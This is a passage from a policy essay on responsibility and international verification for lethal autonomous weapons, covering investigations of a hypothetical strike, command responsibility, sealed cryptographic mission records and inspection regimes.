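Investigators can interview the operator and check their training, workload and behaviour on earlier missions. They can also show the same recording, at the same speed, to other trained operators who don't know the outcome. If nearly all of them notice the van, the operator probably should have noticed it too, though this doesn't prove that the operator did.

### Who investigates

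If the munition hits the van and kills its driver, the unit should preserve the records and report the strike at once. But someone outside its chain of command should investigate, since the commander who signed the authorisation may be at fault. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. In their 2019 guidelines on investigating violations of humanitarian law, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy distinguish criminal investigations from administrative ones. An administrative inquiry can find a faulty display or a bad procedure even if nobody committed a crime. If there are grounds to suspect a war crime, military police or prosecutors must take over, and an international court may act if it has jurisdiction.

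The inquiry should also cover earlier decisions about testing and staffing. It may find no violation, since the duty to verify targets requires effort rather than a correct result, but the state might still pay compensation voluntarily.

### Who is responsible when a condition was breached

The December 2025 negotiating draft affirmed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and Peru supported keeping that principle, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. The principle rules out blaming the munition but does not specify which person is responsible.

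A commander who launches the munition knowing that the imagery is too old is responsible for that decision. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, set out in Article 86 of the Protocol. Superiors are liable under it if they knew, or should have concluded from the information they had, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they failed to take feasible steps to stop it. The doctrine is hard to apply when the machine alone made the error, because a munition is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. It would apply if, for example, a commander knew that operators were routinely bypassing the limits and did nothing.

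An operator may be at fault for failing to stop a strike, but only if they had a duty to intervene and a real chance to do so. If the log shows that the alert arrived eight seconds before impact, or that one person was watching four munitions, investigators should look at whoever approved that arrangement, because otherwise the veto mainly serves to shift blame onto the operator.

War crimes are harder to prove because they usually require a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but not negligence. Most failures of supervision are likely to look like negligence.

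The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows that a serious failure may not lead to a criminal conviction. No autonomous weapon was involved. According to the investigation that US Central Command released in 2016, the crew took off early without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and a communications system failed in flight. The crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. Just before firing, they sent the building's coordinates to headquarters, but nobody there matched them to the list. The attack killed 42 people. The investigators found violations of the law of armed conflict, but did not consider them war crimes because the crew had not meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and nobody stood trial. Critics objected that recklessness can be enough for a war crime.

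A state can be responsible for a violation even if no one is convicted. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, including those of soldiers who disobey orders, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The claimant still has to show a violation, usually without access to the log.

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This claim is too strong when applied to states, which remain responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon. It is more persuasive for individuals, because a court can hardly convict someone of a result they could neither foresee nor prevent.

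Specific conditions can make individual responsibility easier to establish. A national law could make it an offence to launch without a current check, widen a limit without authority or disable the stop command. A prosecutor who can't prove that the commander was willing to kill the van's driver may still be able to prove that the commander broke a 30-minute limit on the age of pictures by signing the authorisation at 21:40 using pictures taken at 18:00.

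## How one state could check another

A state checking another has much less access than a national inquiry, and it has to allow for cheating. After the strike on the van at the canal bridge, for example, Alpha's investigators can read the mission log, but Beta can't, and it has little reason to believe a summary written by the army that fired.

### Why counting weapons fails

Arms-control inspectors have traditionally counted and measured objects. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of ground-launched missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says nuclear verification relies on physical measurements like these, which experts can check against objective standards, and finds no equivalent for AI systems.

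Armed drones show why human control is hard to verify. Around 40 countries have them, according to the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024, in *Verification Is Possible*). Inspectors could easily check a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays and attachment points under the wings, but the countries that own them won't give them up. If the rule concerns only who chooses the target, a state can follow it one day and break it the next with the same aircraft. Inspectors could ask to read the control software, but armed forces would think this far too intrusive, and a state could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

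Türkiye does not accept that the Geneva report requires this kind of access. Its reservation, in the United Nations transcript, covers source code, training data and "proprietary technologies" in general. There are good military reasons for withholding these, as there are for keeping parts of a legal review secret, but the refusal hinders inspectors less than it may seem to. They could learn only some of what they need from the code, which would not show, for example, how many munitions each operator has to supervise.

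### What an outsider could observe

The conditions in the specification for the radar-hunting munition, and the measures negotiated in Geneva, leave evidence in different places.

| Where the evidence is | Requirements | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A receiver for stop commands; a self-destruct mechanism; enough consoles for the number of munitions | Whether the equipment exists |
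| Documents | Legal review; chain of command; training; staffing rules; maximum search area | What the state has ordered its forces to do |
| Exercises | Warning time; the stop command; operators' predictions; behaviour after the link fails | What one crew could do that day with that software |
| Mission records | Who authorised the mission and when; the area and time used; number of strikes; changes to the settings | What happened, if the record is true and complete |
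| Nowhere | Whether the commander weighed proportionality honestly; whether the operator understood the picture | Nothing directly |

Inspecting hardware is most useful for finding missing equipment. If the rule requires a stop command and a captured munition has no receiver, inspectors can tell that it breaks the rule without examining its software. Finding a receiver doesn't prove compliance, because the munition may not act on the commands it receives.

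The last row contains the judgements that matter most in law, because a careless commander can leave much the same evidence as a careful one. The checkable requirements are therefore worth having only if they make careful judgement more likely. A limit on the number of strikes, which the chair dropped from the Geneva draft, would probably have that effect.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking after each attack whether a person had controlled it, rather than trying to prove in advance what a weapon could do. Their treaty would ban weapons that select their own targets, except for some defensive systems against threats too fast for people to respond to. It would still allow remotely operated weapons.

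For each attack, the state would record what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Codes would identify the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps through physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. The state would keep this record, and an international organisation would receive only a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the record. Changing a single bit of the record changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.

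A "glass box" at the console would store the hash and the time of the command. It is called a glass box because inspectors would know exactly how its hardware and software worked. A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and receive the console's hash over the radio link. If the weapon fired before the operator's command, the command can't have caused the shot. If the console's hash is missing from the weapon's box, there is no proof that the console and the weapon were in contact.

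Under the scheme in Altmann's 2024 article, inspectors would collect the hashes on visits or through a secure connection, then ask for some of the original records months later, when the contents could no longer help an enemy. They could choose which attacks to check at random or in response to a suspicion, for example if a swarm had split into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control. The cost should be small because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. But nobody has built or tested the scheme, and Altmann says that researchers still need to study systematically how states could cheat.

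The scheme also needs changes to fit a rule that allows LAWS under conditions. Gubrud and Altmann wanted proof that a person had ordered each shot, but a LAWS normally fires without such an order. If the operator of the radar-hunting munition does not use the veto, there is no command to compare with the time of the strike. The commander's authorisation is then the most important document, and the state has to seal it before launch.

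### A disputed strike, step by step

Suppose Alpha and Beta have joined a protocol of this kind. The times below are invented.

1. In peacetime, they agree what a mission record must contain (roughly the log already described) and set up a registry that neither controls. Alpha registers the serial number of each munition and deposits a fingerprint, meaning a hash, of the approved software and target profile.
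2. At 21:40 Alpha's commander signs the authorisation, which lists the images the commander used and the limits on area, time and strikes. Alpha's computer sends a fingerprint of it to the registry, which replies with a receipt showing the time.
3. The munition takes off at 21:45 and strikes at 21:58. Alpha has one hour to complete the log and deposit a fingerprint of that too.
4. Beta finds the burnt van and a fragment with a serial number. It sends the registry the place, the time and photographs, and asks for an inspection.
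5. Six months later, Alpha gives an inspector the authorisation and the log. The inspector recalculates both fingerprints and compares them with the deposited ones.
6. If they match, the inspector reads the record and checks it against the wreckage, satellite images and witnesses. The questions are the ones a national investigator would ask, such as whether the images were current and whether the operator had 30 seconds' warning.

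The fingerprint needs one refinement. An authorisation is a short form with standard entries, so Beta might guess its contents. If there were a million plausible versions, a computer could calculate the fingerprint of each within seconds and find the one that matched. Alpha can prevent this by adding a long random number, which it keeps secret until the inspection:

fingerprint = H(record, random number)

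H is the public function that calculates the hash. Cryptographers call the hash a commitment because it fixes which record Alpha can later show, without revealing that record. The scheme is secure only if nobody can find two records with the same hash. If researchers found a weakness in H, states would have to hash their stored records again with a new function before anyone could exploit the weakness.

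If Alpha made a single fingerprint of the whole log, it would have to disclose the whole log for an inspector to check any part of it. Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal selected details. Alpha could do this by fingerprinting each part separately. It could then show the times and the search area while withholding images that reveal how well its camera works.

Some information would still leak. Altmann writes that the stored codes would be useless to an enemy who stole them, but the time stamps would show how many missions Alpha flew and when. Alpha could hide the pattern by depositing a fingerprint every minute, mostly for blank records. But it could then cheat by using the spare deposits for several versions of the same authorisation, each with a different search area, and later producing whichever suited it. The registry could prevent that by accepting only one authorisation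 for each serial number, but this would reveal to the registry how many munitions Alpha was using. States would have to decide whether they were more worried about cheating or about revealing this information.

### What a matching fingerprint proves

If the fingerprints match, the record existed at the time of the deposit and nobody has altered it since. This is valuable evidence about the authorisation, because the commander must have written down the reasons before anyone knew the munition would hit a van.

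The match doesn't show that the record was true when Alpha sealed it. Someone may have put a false date on an old photograph, or software may have pressed the buttons while an actor sat at the console. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. They propose collecting evidence that is hard to forge consistently. The deposit deadline makes forgery harder because Alpha would have to forge a record within an hour, before it knows which strikes anyone will dispute. If it had a week, it could wait for the news reports and falsify only the records of disputed strikes.

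The scheme is weaker for munitions that destroy themselves, because the explosion also destroys the weapon's glass box. Altmann suggests that such a weapon should send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station should calculate both hashes. One army's computer then produces both hashes, so comparing them no longer provides an independent check. This is a serious weakness for LAWS, since many of them are loitering munitions.

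A match also can't show that the record is complete. Alpha could leave out the minutes in which an operator asked to stop, or fly a mission without depositing a record. Serial numbers help to catch unrecorded missions. If the fragment at the bridge belongs to a munition with no sealed authorisation, Alpha has broken the protocol, whatever its commander was thinking. Inspectors could also compare the number of munitions missing from Alpha's depots with the number of recorded missions, but wartime losses make this comparison less reliable. If Alpha has 2,000 munitions and loses 3 per cent of them to accidents and enemy attacks on its depots, 60 are missing for innocent reasons, and Alpha could claim that some it had used secretly were lost in the same way.

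Alpha might refuse to open the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation. The treaty would need an exception for records the enemy has destroyed, and a state with something to hide would try to use that exception.

Inspectors who open records at random have a good chance of discovering a common practice. If a fraction *f* of missions broke the conditions and the inspectors open *n* records, the probability that they pick at least one bad mission is:

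1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Checking 30 randomly chosen mission records gives about a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one bad mission if one in twenty was bad, and about a 26 per cent chance if one in a hundred was. This assumes that a bad mission's record shows what went wrong, which is reasonable if the search area was extended without authorisation but not if the operator wasn't paying attention.

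### Evidence that Alpha doesn't control

Beta can look for evidence without Alpha's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes examining crashed drones, which the war in Ukraine has produced in enormous numbers. A recovered drone may hold flight logs, images and video. If it has no way to receive commands in flight, it probably operated autonomously. Investigators could also look for reactions too fast for a person, or for more drones adapting to events than people could coordinate. Intelligence services may also intercept orders. Sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so Kallenborn expects useful clues rather than certainty.

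Kallenborn also treats the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone couldn't act autonomously. That may be true of a drone that recognises vehicles by camera, but it would be misleading for a munition like the Harpy, which doesn't need image recognition.

Checking is harder if the rule permits autonomy under conditions, because showing that a weapon chose its own target no longer shows a breach. Beta would have to look for evidence that Alpha ignored the conditions. It could map where fragments fell and compare those locations with the search areas in Alpha's records. It could also use its own jamming logs. If Beta was jamming every frequency around the bridge when Alpha's munition began an attack there, Alpha would have to explain how that fits its promise that the munition never attacks without a link.

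Researchers have proposed many ways to verify general AI agreements, most of them designed for data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, including security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure their power use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms, mainly for finding covert projects and monitoring declared organisations and chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes from a single study that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A loitering munition carries one small computer, which is destroyed when the weapon explodes, so this kind of monitoring would at most reveal where a state trained the software.

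Methods that rely on people are more useful here. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and interviews can help check even loosely defined commitments, which technical methods often can't. An operator knows whether the unit allows 30 seconds for each alert or has one person watching four munitions. According to Baker and colleagues, the value of such programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Many people would know about a shortage of operators across an army, so it is hard to hide, while a hidden software mode may need only a few engineers. In wartime, though, a soldier who reports to a foreign inspector could face prosecution for treason, so interviews after the war are more realistic.

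### Inspections, reports and demonstrations

States already use several ways of reassuring each other that would work without source code.

| Measure | What other states see | What stays secret | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Consoles, staffing, stored munitions and selected records | Covered equipment and computers that the state has logged off | Change the software before or after the visit |
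| Annual reports and consultation | National law, training and steps taken to meet the rules | Anything the state leaves out | Report rules that its units ignore |
| Demonstrations | A crew supervising and stopping a munition in a staged attack | Code, thresholds and performance elsewhere | Use its best crew, an easy scene or special software |
| Exchange of legal-review practice | Who reviews weapons, and what questions and tests they use | Findings on particular weapons | Describe a procedure that officials skip |

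Managed access is the most intrusive method. It comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which lets one party demand an inspection of a site in another. No inspector may be a national of either state. The team can take air and soil samples at the edge of the site and record the vehicles that leave. The inspected state must provide access, but it may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit how many buildings inspectors can choose to enter. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way, for instance by lifting part of a cover.

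These rules were written for chemicals, and their timing does not suit software. The inspected state may learn which site is involved only 12 hours before the team reaches the country, but it then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. Those five days are ample time to change a munition's software, though they may be too few to clean up every trace of a nerve agent. An engineer could carry the old version out on a memory card, because people who leave the site are exempt from inspection. The state may also log off the computers on which inspectors would hope to find evidence. Managed access would therefore suit consoles, staffing and munition counts better than software. Letting inspectors choose a random sample, as the rules do, would also work well for sealed records, with irrelevant details covered.

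Even a strong right of inspection may go unused. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors had conducted no challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2021, although governments had accused one another of violations. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing is embarrassed, and may face a demand in return.

Amended Protocol II, the CCW's protocol on mines, requires much less. Its parties submit annual reports on matters such as training, legislation and steps taken to meet its technical requirements, according to UNODA's *State submissions of Amended Protocol II national annual reports*. Article 14 commits them to consult one another about problems, but the Protocol has no inspectors. The United Nations' *Final document* (2025) from that year's conference lists reports from 68 of the 107 parties. Four of the 68, including South Korea, withheld all or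 most of their report from the other parties. The conference also failed to agree on its agenda.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye all submitted such reports. A similar form for LAWS could ask each state for the maximum search area it allows, the number of munitions per operator and what its weapons do when they lose their communications link. Nobody could check the answers immediately, but inspectors, journalists and the state's own soldiers could compare them with later events. Because the answers would be definite, a government caught lying couldn't claim that it had understood "control" differently.

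Observers at a demonstration can test claims that a state makes on a form. European states already observe each other's manoeuvres, and Altmann wants to extend this practice to remotely operated weapons. In a demonstration of the radar-hunting munition, observers could place their own civilian vehicles near a dummy radar and watch whether the crew stopped the strike. If they also picked the crew and the munition at random, the host would find it harder to show only its best people.

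Inspectors still couldn't be sure that the munition carried the same software as those at the front. The host could display a matching fingerprint, but the munition could be rigged to report the fingerprint of one program while running another. Security features that prove what a chip is running might eventually solve this, although Baker and colleagues say the technology still has unsolved problems and depends on trust in the chip's supplier. Armies are unlikely to put a chip vetted by their rivals into a weapon any time soon.

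The least intrusive measure is for states to share how they review weapons for legality, which some already do. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS encouraged voluntary exchanges, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The Australian government has convened three expert meetings since 2023, and government experts presented their national procedures at the one in Geneva in March 2025. Such talks can't reveal that a state ignores its lawyers, but states could learn more from them if each country's lawyers reviewed the same fictional weapon. If one team approved a munition with no radio link for use over a port and the others refused, everyone would see the disagreement without learning anything about a real weapon. UNODA lists four scenario workshops that UNIDIR held for delegates during the final negotiating week, so the format is familiar.

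### Does an unverifiable rule bind only the honest?

An army that gives its operators 30 seconds to stop each strike will sometimes lose a target. If its enemy has signed the same rule and secretly ignores it, the army that complies will lose aircraft and soldiers as a result. Its state can't quickly withdraw either, because leaving a CCW protocol takes a year, and a state that is fighting when the year ends remains bound until the war is over. Altmann warns that fear of cheating can push even honest parties to secretly keep forbidden weapons.

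The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and ran a huge secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, see the same risk for autonomous weapons, which states can also develop with civilian equipment and hide fairly easily. They studied 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. This also looks like a bad time to ask rivals for access to their newest weapons. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026.

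Humanitarian law mostly works without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers as rules that states regularly respect although nobody verifies compliance. These are favourable cases, because the weapons offer little military advantage and leave distinctive injuries. Autonomous weapons may offer a large advantage, and the victims' injuries won't show whether an operator had time to intervene. The rules on proportionality and precautions are a closer comparison. States break them often, and sometimes flagrantly, but armies also train soldiers to follow them, employ lawyers to apply them and cancel attacks because of them. An unverified rule can change what an army does if its officers take it seriously, which varies between armies.

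The objection is also weaker for conditions that spell out existing duties. A state already has to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, whether or not its enemy does the same. If the state can feasibly give an operator time to do this, a rule requiring a warning takes away little that the state was entitled to. The objection is stronger for new restrictions, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a state would give up something it considers lawful.

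Detection after the fact is also more likely to expose a policy of breaches than a single breach. Suppose each breach has a 2 per cent chance of coming to light. One breach will almost certainly stay secret, but the chance that at least one of 200 comes out is about 98 per cent. That figure is too high if the state hides every breach by the same method, because the risks are then not independent. Even so, it suggests that an army would struggle to keep a routine secret through a long war if many of its own soldiers knew it was illegal.

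A sudden breach is harder to deal with. A state could follow the conditions for years while keeping a software version that removes the veto, then load it on the first day of a war. By the time anyone proved this, the fighting might be over. Gubrud and Altmann expected that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need large-scale testing, which would be hard to hide. If LAWS are permitted with conditions, however, a state can test autonomous attack openly and remove the conditions later. A complete ban would be easier to verify in this respect, because the testing itself would be a breach.

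States with a strong fear of surprise will therefore want more than sealed records before they accept burdensome limits. Even proof that verification works may not persuade them. Altmann recalls that the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, partly over doubts about verification, and that the United States has still not ratified it despite two later National Academies studies of the technical issues. Governments sometimes complain about verification when they dislike the rule itself. Verification also needs to be backed by a response to proven violations. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what that response should be, and under the CCW's consensus rule the accused state would have a say in it.

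A few states could start sealing records without waiting for a treaty. Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary that would hold the fingerprints and confirm on request that a record is authentic. States would have an incentive to take part because a government falsely accused of bombing a bus could show that its evidence predates the accusation. But if each government decides which of its records to open, it will open the ones that clear it and plead secrecy for the rest. The participants should therefore agree beforehand that the intermediary chooses which records to open.
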